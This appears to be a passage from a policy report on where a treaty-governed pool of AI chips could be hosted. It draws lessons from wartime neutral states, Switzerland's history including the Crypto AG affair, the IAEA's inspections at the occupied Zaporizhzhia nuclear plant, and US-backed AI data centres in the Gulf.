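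These studies probably understate the danger to a chip host. The definition of a buffer state in the Knowt notes excludes states between rivals separated by an ocean, so Iceland would not have counted as one in 1940. Yet Britain acted on the same fear that Fazal describes. A large chip pool could create that fear anywhere within reach of both rivals' forces. Troops could also seize a single site without ending the state's existence, and the decline in state deaths since 1945 is weak evidence of how often that happens.

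The decline may not last. In *Tanisha Fazal* (E-International Relations, 2014), an interview given after Russia took Crimea, Fazal described Ukraine as arguably a buffer and doubted that the norm against conquest would last forever. Fazal also guessed that the West would have reacted much more strongly if Russia had tried to take the whole country. When Russia tried this in 2022, Western governments imposed far heavier sanctions and sent large amounts of arms, but they sent no troops, and Ukraine's survival has depended mainly on its own army.

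### Why some neutrals survived

Legal status explains the least about which neutral states escaped occupation. Switzerland, Luxembourg and Iceland all entered the Second World War as permanently neutral states, but Luxembourg and Iceland were occupied. The other five states in the table that escaped occupation had no such status.

Armed defence has a mixed record. Belgium had about 600,000 men under arms in May 1940 and surrendered after 18 days, while Ireland had a tiny army and nobody invaded. The best evidence for defence comes from the Baltic. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania admitted Soviet garrisons in 1939 and lost their independence the next year. Finland refused similar demands, fought for 105 days and survived as a state. For a chip host, an army that would eventually lose is still worth having if it can hold out for the few days that staff might need to disable the machines.

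Location better explains which neutrals were invaded. Germany went through Belgium to reach France, and took Norway for its coast and the iron ore route along it. Other neutrals were farther out of the way, with Ireland behind Britain, Spain and Portugal beyond the Pyrenees, and Turkey at the far end of the Balkans. Sweden was in the middle of the fighting, but once Germany held Norway, it could get what it wanted from Sweden by asking and had no need to invade.

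Location cannot explain why the Netherlands stayed neutral throughout the First World War but was invaded by Germany in 1940. In the first war, the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, left the country out of the invasion plan because he expected a British blockade and wanted a neutral port through which Germany could import goods. By 1940, German commanders wanted Dutch airfields, or at least to keep Britain from using them.

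The Dutch case suggests that being useful protects a neutral only when an invasion would destroy what makes it useful. A neutral port stops being neutral once German troops occupy it, but an airfield works for anyone who captures it. Chips would also work for whoever captured them, unless the treaty can arrange for them to stop working if seized. The host would then be in about the best position a neutral can be in, because its chips would be useful to both sides only as long as it stayed independent.

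These conclusions rest on few cases. Most come from one war, and the same German leadership decided many of them. This is too little evidence to put numbers on the four explanations, but location and usefulness fit the cases much better than legal status does.

### Neutrality in 2026

Finland and Sweden, two of Europe's best-known non-aligned states, have abandoned non-alignment. Finland applied to join NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and became a member in April 2023. Sweden followed in March 2024. Part of the argument for joining was that Russia had taken Crimea in 2014 even though Ukraine had been non-aligned by law since 2010.

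Finland's change of status took eleven months, half the time Phillips-Robins and colleagues give for building a data centre in the fastest country they studied. A treaty that places chips in a country because it is neutral would therefore need terms for what happens to them if that country joins an alliance, possibly before the site opens.

Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta are the four European Union members that remain neutral, according to Euronews' *Call to arms* (2026). Austria adopted its neutrality law in October 1955, after promising Moscow it would be neutral so that Soviet occupation troops would leave. Its foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, argues that "neutrality alone does not protect us" but concedes that there is no majority for joining NATO in parliament or among the public, according to Defense News' *Austria is torn over age old question of neutrality and NATO* (2025).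 In October 2026 she went further and called for an EU army, according to Heute's *Neutralität schützt nicht* (2026).

Many Austrians seem to share the doubt but don't want to give up neutrality. The journalist Johannes Huber (2026), in *Österreichs Ja-aber-Neutralität*, cites annual University of Innsbruck surveys in which about 80% of respondents see neutrality as part of the national identity, but only a third think it protects the country from attack. In another poll this spring, 74% supported closer defence cooperation through the EU. An article of Austria's constitution already lets the country take full part in a common EU defence policy without breaking the neutrality law. The government has delayed its new security strategy for months, which Huber attributes to fear of a public debate about neutrality.

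Austria could thus remain legally neutral while its defence became steadily more integrated with that of other European countries. That might not trouble the United States, but China would have to decide whether a country in a European defence system made up mostly of American allies was neutral enough to guard Chinese chips.

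## Switzerland as a neutral host, from 1939 to today

Switzerland is the country people most often suggest as a neutral home for AI institutions. No army has invaded it since the Napoleonic Wars, and it already hosts CERN, the Red Cross and many United Nations agencies. Its record since 1939 suggests it would be very unlikely to steal a pool of chips but might quietly help whichever great power had the most leverage over it.

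### How it stayed out of the Second World War

*Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002) is the fullest account of Switzerland's dealings with Nazi Germany. It is the final report of the Independent Commission of Experts Switzerland – Second World War, usually called the Bergier Commission after its chairman. The Swiss parliament set up the commission in 1996 and gave it access to the archives of private companies, including banks.

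After France fell in June 1940, the Axis powers and Vichy France surrounded Switzerland. The army's commander, Henri Guisan, moved most of the remaining troops from the borders and lowlands to a fortified zone in the Alps called the redoubt. The number of soldiers on active duty fell from about 450,000 in July to 150,000 in October. This left the main cities thinly defended, and one Swiss colonel thought a single German tank regiment could have reached Bern. In August, an army report found that 75% of the troops no longer expected an order to fight if Germany attacked. German officers drew up invasion plans, but Hitler never used them.

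The Alpine railways gave Germany a reason to leave Switzerland alone. Britain's blockade had cut off the coal that Italy used to import by sea, so Germany had to supply Italy overland. Coal shipments through Switzerland rose from 1.4 million tons in 1938 to 5.8 million in 1941. If Germany invaded, it had to assume that the Swiss would blow up the tunnels and bridges before it could capture them.

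That threat was partly a bluff. Preparing the demolitions was expensive and could endanger trains, and the railway lobby opposed it. Engineers did not mine the tunnels until the summer of 1942, and then only partially. Fortunately for the Swiss, the Germans seem to have believed from 1940 that the charges were already in place.

For a chip host, the equivalent would be a mechanism that disables the chips during an invasion. Data centre operators might resist installing one for the same reasons the railways did. The Swiss threat also worked only because Switzerland kept the tunnels open to Axis trains. Otherwise, Germany would have had much less to lose by attacking. A chip host relying on this kind of deterrence would have to keep supplying computing time to the country that threatened it, and that country would probably want more than the treaty allowed.

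Coal transit was one of several services that Switzerland provided. The figures in the table come from the Bergier Commission.

| Service | Scale | Importance to the Axis |
|---|---|---|
| Coal transit to Italy | 5.8 million tons in 1941 | 51% of Italy's coal imports that year |
| Gold purchases by the Swiss National Bank | 1.23 billion francs from Germany's central bank, 1940–45 | Gave Germany francs to buy tungsten, oil and other materials abroad |
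| Arms, ammunition and fuses | 606 million francs to Germany, 1940–44 | About 1% of Germany's finished armaments, but probably over 10% of its time fuses |
| State credit for German purchases | More than 1 billion francs by 1944 | Let Germany buy Swiss goods without paying at once |

Britain bought only 28 million francs' worth of Swiss arms, ammunition and fuses in the same five years, nearly all of it in 1940. The Swiss government kept the real size of the credit to Germany secret, partly because it worried how the Allies would react. Customs officers systematically searched the transit trains only once, in July 1941 after a British complaint, and found nothing. The Bergier Commission concluded that the loans, some of the arms exports and the lax checks on transit violated the law of neutrality.

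Switzerland had little room to refuse German demands. It imported about half its food at the start of the war and depended on German coal, which Germany sometimes withheld to apply pressure. When a member of parliament asked in 1941 how later generations would judge the government, the economics minister, Walther Stampfli, replied that he cared more about what the present generation would say "if it had no coal and nothing to ...".

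It is hard to tell how much these services contributed to Switzerland's survival. In 1943 two of Hitler's senior officials wanted to cut off raw materials to force the Swiss to supply more, but Hitler stopped them because he did not want to lose Swiss supplies altogether. This is decent evidence that Switzerland's usefulness led Germany to show some restraint, although Germany also had few troops to spare by then. The commission credits Switzerland's survival mainly to the Allied armies and good luck.

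### Foreign control behind Swiss names

Switzerland has already helped a great power evade an arms control treaty. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German weapons development after the First World War, so German companies moved some of it to neutral countries. The Bergier Commission describes how the aircraft maker Dornier opened an assembly plant just across the Swiss border, and how a German firm perfected a 20-millimetre cannon near Zurich under an agreement with the German army. A factory in Solothurn developed weapons for the German arms maker Rheinmetall, which partly owned it. The factory's chairman later became Switzerland's economics minister. Swiss authorities tolerated all this work, which the commission considers a greater contribution to German rearmament than the finished weapons Switzerland sold to Germany.

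Before and during the Second World War, some German companies hid their foreign assets behind Swiss owners. Helping them was not a crime in Switzerland, even if the Swiss partners lied to their own government about it. Directors of the Union Bank of Switzerland took part in one such scheme for German insurers.

The most damaging case for Switzerland's reputation was a later one, that of Crypto AG, a company in Zug. It sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*, the machines were built so that the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, could break the codes and read customers' secret messages.

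GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, investigated the Crypto AG case after journalists obtained an internal American history of the operation. According to GPDel's report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), American agencies had worked with the firm's Swedish owner since the 1950s. They and the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, became joint owners in 1970, and the BND left at the end of 1993. The company operated until 2018.

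Swiss foreign intelligence learned in autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company was exporting machines with weak encryption. It did not stop the exports, but collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the codes too, and it later did so with the consent of the American agencies. GPDel concluded that this made the Swiss authorities jointly responsible for what the company did.

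Swiss ministers did not know about the Crypto AG operation, and no defence minister learned of it until 2019. The federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995, after a salesman whom Iran had jailed for spying began to question it in public. They gave up without establishing who owned it, although another branch of the Swiss state already knew.

Scholars disagree about whether the affair broke Switzerland's neutrality. The international lawyer Oliver Diggelmann told Swissinfo that it clearly did, because Switzerland had acted as a "sidekick" for American spying. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel thought the question mattered only if the authorities had known. Since an official Swiss agency knew for more than 25 years, Diggelmann's view seems more persuasive, at least for the period after 1993.

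A chip site could fail in the same way. It could have Swiss guards and a Swiss operating company and still run a patron's secret training jobs, known to a few intelligence officers but to no minister. The best protection is probably the kind of access the Swiss government had as a Crypto AG customer. GPDel believes that the company never sold weak machines to Swiss authorities, who could check the equipment and even influence its design. Each party to a chip treaty would need similar access to the hardware, the software and the records of what the chips had run, because a Swiss certificate would not be enough.

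The treaty would also have to override Swiss law, which still lets a foreign intelligence service use a Swiss company to gather information about other countries, as long as it does so together with the Swiss service. GPDel asked the government to decide in principle how much freedom the defence ministry should have, and to weigh the political consequences before any such operation, but it did not ask parliament to ban the practice.

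### Sanctions, tariffs and the 2026 vote

Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia. It did so after some hesitation and under international pressure, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*. Russia responded that Switzerland was no longer neutral, and in August it refused to let Swiss diplomats represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow. Switzerland did resist some Western requests. For example, it would not let Germany pass on Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, because Swiss law on arms exports forbade it.

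In 2025 the United States put pressure on Switzerland over trade rather than a war. In August it imposed a 39% tariff on most Swiss goods, compared with 15% on those from the European Union. The Swiss president, Karin Keller-Sutter, had flown to Washington two days earlier and returned without a deal. In November a group of Swiss business executives visited President Trump in the Oval Office, bringing a Rolex desk clock and an engraved gold bar. Ten days later the two governments announced that the tariff would fall to 15%. In return, Switzerland agreed to cut tariffs on American fish, seafood and some farm products and admit limited amounts of American meat duty-free. Swiss companies also promised to invest $200 billion in the United States.

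These concessions were commercial and do not show that Switzerland would break a security treaty to get a tariff lowered. But the deal came just over three months after the new tariff, and the United States never had to threaten force. An American government that wanted more access to a chip pool could use the same method and call it a trade dispute.

The United States could also put more direct pressure on a Swiss site, because American companies design most of the chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that gave 18 close partners almost unlimited access to advanced AI chips. Switzerland was not among them and would have faced a cap on its imports. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but a Swiss site would still need American permission for many of its replacements and spare parts.

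On 27 September 2026, Swiss voters decided on a constitutional amendment that would have limited their government's discretion. Pro Switzerland, a campaign group, had collected signatures for the proposal, known as a popular initiative. The group objected to Switzerland's support for the EU sanctions, as New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026) explains. The Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* summarises the proposed text, which would have made neutrality "perpetual and armed". It would have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on countries at war, except United Nations sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions. It would also have barred cooperation with a military alliance unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be.

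The initiative lost in every canton, with 70.1% of voters against. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said the result was not a vote against neutrality. The government can still decide on sanctions case by case and work with partners when this makes the country safer, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

That flexibility may suit Switzerland, but it makes the country less predictable as a host. If China had a million chips in Switzerland and a war began over Taiwan, the Swiss government would have to decide whether sanctions on China included cutting off its access to those chips. The EU and the United States would probably press it to do so. The initiative would have settled much of this in advance. Without it, the chip treaty would need a clause exempting the site from any Swiss sanctions, and China would have to believe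 Switzerland would honour the clause in a crisis.

### What Switzerland offers now

At a World Economic Forum session in January 2026, Swiss State Secretary Alexandre Fasel promoted Switzerland as a location for digital embassies, which are data centres that a country keeps abroad under its own legal control. Estonia pioneered the idea by storing copies of government data in Luxembourg. The Forum was drafting a standard framework so that governments would not have to negotiate each agreement from scratch, and planned to consult on it for a year. dig.watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Fasel compared the framework to the Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects ordinary embassies.

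Under that convention, the host country's officials may not enter an embassy without permission. The same rule would give a country that stored chips in Switzerland a clear legal claim if the Swiss seized them. But a chip treaty would have to let inspectors in while keeping the Swiss police out, because an owner that could refuse entry to everyone could train whatever it liked inside. Immunity is also only a legal protection. Iranian militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 with their government's support and held its staff for 444 days.

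Switzerland also supports the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which gives governments, international organisations and researchers access to Swiss computing and expertise. About Switzerland's *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the network's purpose as AI for the public good. Countries from Africa, Asia and Europe are taking part, according to Fasel. The network's main machine is Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano. Swiss universities used Alps to develop Apertus, an openly published language model.

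ICAIN shows that Switzerland can share a computer among many countries, but on a much smaller scale than a treaty would need. The Alps supercomputer has about 10,800 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to one H100, so a pool of a million H100s would be more than 90 times as large. There is also little reason to fight over Alps, because several private companies own far more computing power.

President Guy Parmelin announced at the global AI summit in New Delhi that Geneva will host the next one in 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, first publicly proposed a "CERN for AI" at a conference in the city in 2017, according to GCSP, a Geneva security policy institute. Yet Switzerland may have no part in the European Union's version. A European Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo in 2025 that the project was normally for EU countries and that the comparison with CERN was only symbolic (*Switzerland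 risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*). Being outside the EU helps Switzerland look neutral, but it also makes it easier for the EU to exclude it.

### Could both rivals rely on it?

The strongest argument for Switzerland as a host is that it is unlikely to take the chips itself. Much of the Swiss economy depends on foreigners trusting the country with their money, and stealing the chips would put that business at risk. Switzerland also has no leading AI developer that would be an obvious user of stolen chips, although Google and OpenAI both have researchers in Zurich who would know how to run them. An invasion is also unlikely, since all its neighbours are friendly and most belong to NATO.

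Switzerland's location is a problem from China's point of view, because every road, power line and data cable into the country crosses a state that belongs to the EU or is closely tied to it. Swiss trade and credit favoured the Axis when the Axis surrounded the country. During the Cold War, Switzerland leaned towards the West. In 1951, under American pressure, it informally agreed to restrict exports of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, and the Swiss firm Crypto AG spied for the Americans for decades. The 2022 sanctions against Russia again aligned Switzerland with its neighbours.

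The pattern has exceptions. Switzerland has had a free trade agreement with China since 2014, and it did not adopt the EU's 2021 sanctions over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It has also been willing to investigate its own past more thoroughly than many governments would. But the Bergier Commission published its final report 57 years after the war, and GPDel's inquiry came 27 years after Swiss intelligence learned who owned Crypto AG. A million H100s could repeat the largest known training run in about a week, so a chip treaty would need to expose secret cooperation within days.

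Chinese leaders would therefore have good reason to reject Switzerland as the sole host of a pool that included their chips, unless Chinese inspectors were permanently on site and could shut the machines down themselves. Switzerland could host the treaty's inspectorate much more easily. The inspectorate would need offices, laboratories and diplomatic immunity, which Geneva already provides to many organisations, and a country that seized its headquarters would gain no computing power.

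## The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant: occupation under international inspection

Some of a chip treaty's inspectorate staff would have to work at the chip site, wherever the inspectorate had its headquarters, and they might be there when an invader arrived. The closest precedent is the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southeastern Ukraine. Russian troops captured it in March 2022, and staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, have been there since that September. They have tracked the nuclear material and arranged truces for repairs, but Russia still holds the plant and has put its own company in charge.

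### The plant and its capture

Zaporizhzhia is Europe's largest nuclear plant. Its six reactors have a combined capacity of 5.7 gigawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). That would be enough to run four pools of a million H100s each. Before the war, the plant produced about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity. Most of its staff live in Enerhodar, the town next to it.

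Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994 as a country without nuclear weapons. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1998, and a protocol gave inspectors wider access from 2006. The inspectors use cameras, seals and regular counts of the fuel to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The agreement was meant to catch cheating by Ukraine, and it gave the agency no means of stopping another country from seizing the Zaporizhzhia plant. A chip treaty modelled on it would also leave inspectors unable to stop another country from seizing the chips.

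On 3 March 2022, a week after the invasion began, the IAEA's Board of Governors called on Russia to stop all actions against Ukrainian nuclear facilities. That night a Russian armoured column attacked the plant. A training building caught fire during the fighting, and Russian forces controlled the plant by morning. Ukraine told the IAEA on 4 March that it no longer controlled any of the nuclear material there. The Ukrainian operators kept working, but within two days the agency reported that they needed the Russian commander's approval for any technical decision.

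### Inspection under occupation

The IAEA took almost six months to get people into the plant. Russia and Ukraine argued over the terms and the route, partly because Ukraine feared that a visit through Russian-held territory would imply recognition of the occupation. On 1 September 2022 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, led a team across the front line. Some of its members stayed, and the agency has rotated staff through the plant ever since.

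The inspectors measure conditions against two lists that Grossi drew up. The first, which he presented two days before the plant's capture, has seven "pillars" that apply to any nuclear site in a war: intact buildings, working safety equipment, staff free from undue pressure, outside power, open supply routes, radiation monitoring with emergency planning, and reliable contact with the regulator. In May 2023 he added five principles for Zaporizhzhia alone. Nobody should attack the plant or fire from it, or use it as a base for heavy weapons or for troops who could attack from it. Nor should anyone endanger its outside power, leave essential equipment open to sabotage, or undermine the other four principles.

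Neither list is a treaty. The UN General Assembly called on both sides to follow them in 2024, but a year later the plant still fell short on six of the seven pillars, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025).

The agency has nonetheless learned a lot with few staff. In the summer of 2025 it had at most 14 at a time across five Ukrainian nuclear sites. Its inspectors at Zaporizhzhia regularly visited the reactor halls, control rooms and fuel stores, watched tests of the emergency generators and took their own radiation readings. The cameras and seals sent all their data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, though the connection, which ran over local networks, had failed several times in 2022, once for almost two weeks.

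More than three years after Ukraine lost control of the plant's nuclear material, the IAEA had found no sign that anyone had diverted it. That is a success for remote monitoring, but weak evidence that monitoring deterred theft. Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons and plenty of reactor fuel, so it had little use for Ukraine's material. A great power that occupied a chip site, by contrast, would probably want the chips.

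Russia also controlled what else the inspectors could see. In the summer of 2025 armed troops kept them out of the western parts of the turbine halls, and they could not confirm that the plant was free of heavy weapons. They had not entered the central warehouse since July 2024, so they could not check all the spare parts. Security personnel sometimes stopped staff from speaking openly. When fighting damaged a nearby switchyard in February 2026, the inspectors asked to see it, but the IAEA said its teams had been refused access there "for several years".

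Rooms closed to inspectors would matter more at a chip site than at a nuclear plant. A reactor is too large to hide in part of a turbine hall, but a single rack can hold more than 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

### A Russian operator

For the first seven months of the occupation, Ukraine's state nuclear company, Energoatom, kept running the plant while Russian troops controlled it. On 30 September 2022 a Russian patrol detained the plant's director, Ihor Murashov, and the Russians expelled him to Ukrainian-held territory a few days later. On 5 October President Vladimir Putin signed a decree declaring the plant Russian federal property. A new subsidiary of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, took over its operation.

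The subsidiary needed people who knew the plant, so Russian managers pressed the Ukrainian staff to sign contracts with it. Many refused or left. In February 2024 the managers barred anyone still employed by Energoatom from the site. Plant management then told the IAEA that the subsidiary had 4,500 employees, compared with about 12,000 at the plant before the war. Russia was still detaining some Ukrainian staff in September 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026).

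The smaller workforce has kept the shut-down reactors safe, partly because Rosatom runs reactors of the same Soviet design in Russia. American or Chinese troops at a chip site could likewise call on engineers who already run similar machines. A walkout by local technicians would therefore probably delay them by weeks at most, though sabotage could delay them for much longer.

Russia has also replaced the plant's Ukrainian permits one by one. Permits issued before 30 September 2022 stay valid until Russian licences replace them, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator issues licence for Zaporizhzhia dry storage facility*. The regulator, Rostekhnadzor, licensed Unit 1 in December 2025 and Unit 2 in February 2026. In October it licensed Unit 6 until 2036, according to the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, in *ЗАЭС получила лицензию Ростехнадзора на эксплуатацию энергоблока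 №6* (2026).

Rosatom says these documents settle the plant's legal status as a Russian facility, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Russia issues licence for ZNPP 2*. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2025) called the first licence "legally null and void". Most governments agree with Ukraine, but Russia still runs the plant.

The IAEA's member states have tried to end Russia's occupation of the plant by resolution. In November 2022 the agency's board refused to recognise Russia's attempt to take ownership of the plant. In 2023 the General Conference, in which all members vote, called for unauthorised military and other personnel to leave at once and for the plant's return to full Ukrainian control. It passed another such resolution in 2025, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA adopts resolution calling on Russia to withdraw from Zaporizhzhia NPP*. Russia ignored them all. The IAEA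 has no troops to enforce its resolutions, and Russia can veto any action by the UN Security Council.

### Power cuts and repair truces

A shut-down nuclear plant still needs electricity to cool its reactors and spent fuel pools. Zaporizhzhia had ten outside power lines before the war. The fighting disabled eight, leaving a 750-kilovolt main line and a 330-kilovolt backup. Both cross the front from Ukrainian-held territory.

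The longest blackout began on 23 September 2025, when damage on the Russian-held side cut the main power line. Each government blamed the other. The backup line had been down since May, so diesel generators designed for short emergencies supplied the plant for a month. Grossi negotiated local ceasefires so that crews could repair the lines on both sides of the front, and the main line was restored on 23 October.

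The table lists this blackout and five others. Data on the shorter ones come from the IAEA's 2025 report and two of its regular bulletins, *Update 333* and *Update 348*.

| Loss of all outside power | Count since the war began | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2025 | 9th | Almost 4 hours |
| 23 September 2025 | 10th | 30 days |
| 13 December 2025 | 12th | More than 2 hours |
| 26 April 2026 | 15th | About 1 hour |
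| 20 August 2026 | 26th | 18 days |
| 25 November 2026 | 28th | 11 days |

More than half of the 28 losses have thus come since mid-December 2025. During the latest, the plant stopped heating its buildings in freezing weather and ran some cooling pumps only intermittently to save fuel. It then received 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly its first delivery since March, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026).

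World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026) reports that the two armies observed a ninth local truce on 5 December, and that repairs to the backup line restored power that evening. Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, said his operators were working with Ukrainian specialists on the reconnection. The plant now depends on that single line because the main one has been out of service since 24 March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026).

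These nine truces are probably the inspectors' best achievement, though none has changed who controls the site. They worked because both governments wanted the repairs. Ukraine considers the plant its own and would suffer from an accident, and Russia has troops and staff inside.

The agency seems to avoid saying who caused the damage, in order to keep both sides talking. It usually says only that a line failed "reportedly" because of military activity. Greenpeace Ukraine's *Russian military and false flag sabotage operations at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power* (2026) blames Russian sabotage, and counts 296 days in the year to March 2026 on which at least one of the two lines was down. Chip inspectors would face the same conflict, because they might lose their access if they named a violator, but other governments would need a name before they could respond.

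### Restraint, and how much of it to credit to inspectors

No reactor at Zaporizhzhia has generated electricity since September 2022, and all six are in cold shutdown. Grossi has argued throughout that restarting one during the fighting would be unsafe. In 2025 he said that he and Likhachev had a "common view" on this, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator issues operating licence for second Zaporizhzhia unit*. Rosatom still says it is preparing every unit to generate power.

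Rosatom might well have waited to start a reactor even without the inspectors. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 drained the reservoir that had supplied the plant's cooling water, and wells provide enough only for reactors that are shut down. The plant also keeps losing its last remaining power line, which is another reason not to start a reactor there.

The evidence on attacks is similarly mixed. *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour, 2026) reports that a drone hit a turbine on 30 May 2026, which the IAEA described as the first military activity to directly affect the site since April 2024. That is a long gap for a plant on the front line. Foreign witnesses may have helped deter attacks, but fear of a radioactive release was probably more important. Even that fear does not always prevent attacks, since a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah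 nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates in May 2026 (IAEA, 2026).

The inspectors have also lost some of their instruments. Rostampour reports that by July 2026 more than two thirds of the radiation monitors around Zaporizhzhia seemed to have stopped transmitting because of damage or power cuts. There has been no radioactive release, but detecting one would now take longer.

### Proposals for a neutral custodian

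American peace proposals have included something close to the neutral host that a chip treaty would need. In April 2025, US officials suggested making the plant neutral territory under American control, according to Meduza's *Trump administration has proposed making Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant neutral territory* (2025). They did not say how much land this would cover or how the United States would oversee it.

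By December the United States was proposing to share the plant with Ukraine and Russia. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy called this unfair and said "this is our station", according to Euromaidan Press' *Zelenskyy calls US three-way split of Zaporizhzhia plant “unfair”* (2025). In another version, the United States would run the plant alone and send electricity to Ukraine and Russia. Charter 97's *Russia Refuses To Hand Over Zaporizhzhya NPP To Full U.S. Control* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Russia rejected this version.

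Likhachev has offered to discuss international cooperation on the plant's commercial side but insists on a Russian operator under Russian law, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom hopes for four foreign unit start-ups in 2026*. A Ukrainian official told the Kyiv Independent that continued Russian control was unacceptable. At the end of November 2026, Kyrylo Budanov, a senior Ukrainian official, said that negotiators had discussed ending the plant's occupation but that Russia and Ukraine had not agreed on territory, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН's *Во время переговоров поднимался вопрос деоккупации ЗАЭС* (2026).

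Both refusals make sense, because Russia would have had to give up a plant it already held and Ukraine a plant it legally owned. If the United States could not install a custodian after the capture, despite its considerable leverage over both countries, a chip treaty's inspectorate is unlikely to succeed. Governments would have to agree on who commands a chip site before anyone seizes it.

### How chips differ from reactors

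The reactors at Zaporizhzhia cannot be moved, so inspectors have always known where to look. Chips are far easier to move. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so a million H100s in their servers would weigh about 16,000 tonnes and fill about 800 lorries. Each lorry would carry around 1,200 chips, which would have cost more than $40 million when the H100 was released. An occupier could spread the chips over dozens of secret sites, and returning the building to its host would then achieve little.

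This difference mostly helps the thief, although chips do no computing in transit and need a new building with power and cooling. In principle the host could also evacuate them before an invasion, which Ukraine could not do with its reactors. But the plant fell in one night, and evacuating the chips in 800 lorries would require much more warning than that.

Because damage to a reactor would be dangerous, Ukraine could not bomb the captured plant to deny it to Russia, and it had good reason to keep supplying the site with electricity. A government that lost a chip site could cut the power at once without endangering anyone nearby. Generators would be a poor substitute, because a pool drawing 1.4 gigawatts would burn 100 tonnes of diesel, the amount delivered to Zaporizhzhia in December, in about 20 minutes. If the occupier connected the site to its own grid, the host or an ally could still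 destroy the chips from the air with little harm to anyone outside the site.

Chips are therefore a better thing to lose than a nuclear plant if the aim is to stop an occupier from using what it has taken. But a data centre would be harder to keep intact, because an attacker has less to fear from hitting one, as Iran's strike in the Gulf suggests. Inspectors would also lose their most successful role, arranging truces for repairs. Ukraine agreed to those truces because it feared an accident, but it would have had no reason to help reconnect a data centre full of stolen chips.

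Inspectors would find it harder to tell what an occupied chip site was doing than what an occupied reactor was doing. People on site can easily see whether a reactor is generating power, but a data centre gives off much the same heat whether it is answering customers' questions or training a banned model. Cameras and seals could show that every chip was still in its rack, but the occupier could still be using the chips to break the treaty. The inspectors would need access to the software and records of what the chips had run, or built-in controls that the occupier could not remove. Russia kept the IAEA out of the plant's central warehouse, so an occupier might well refuse both.

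Russia has held Zaporizhzhia for more than four and a half years without feeding the plant's output into the Russian grid, but the reactors could still be useful after a peace deal. Chips would lose much of their value over such a delay, so an occupier without reliable power to run them might end up with outdated machines.

With reliable power, though, the occupier could finish a large training run long before inspectors arrived. The IAEA took almost six months to reach Zaporizhzhia. In that time, a million H100s could repeat the largest known training run about 30 times, or three times at a tenth of the speed. Chip inspectors would have to be on site before the troops arrived. They would also need their own means of disabling the machines, whereas the IAEA's staff at Zaporizhzhia can only monitor and advise.

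## AI data centres in the Gulf: foreign chips in a war zone

The closest existing case of smaller states holding a great power's frontier AI chips is in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia each reached agreements with the United States on very large data centres using American chips. Neither country has tried to seize the chips, though only a small part of the planned capacity exists so far. But a third country, Iran, hit Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain with drones in March 2026, and half a year later Amazon announced that it could not restore some of the data stored there.

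### The agreements and the export licences

On 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and operate it with American partners, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers would get the computing power. The UAE promised to prevent anyone from diverting the chips and to help tighten checks on customers.

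The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres for Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, in return for Nvidia chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the site's landlord. G42 would therefore hardly resist if the Emirati state ever wanted the site, although OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to run the machines in the first large cluster, Stargate UAE.

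Stargate UAE would draw 1 gigawatt and cost $30 billion. With recent Nvidia chips, it would hold about a million H100-equivalents, so private companies are already planning a site in a small state with as much computing power as a million-chip pool. The full campus would hold about five million, a quarter of the world's stock in March 2026. It could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

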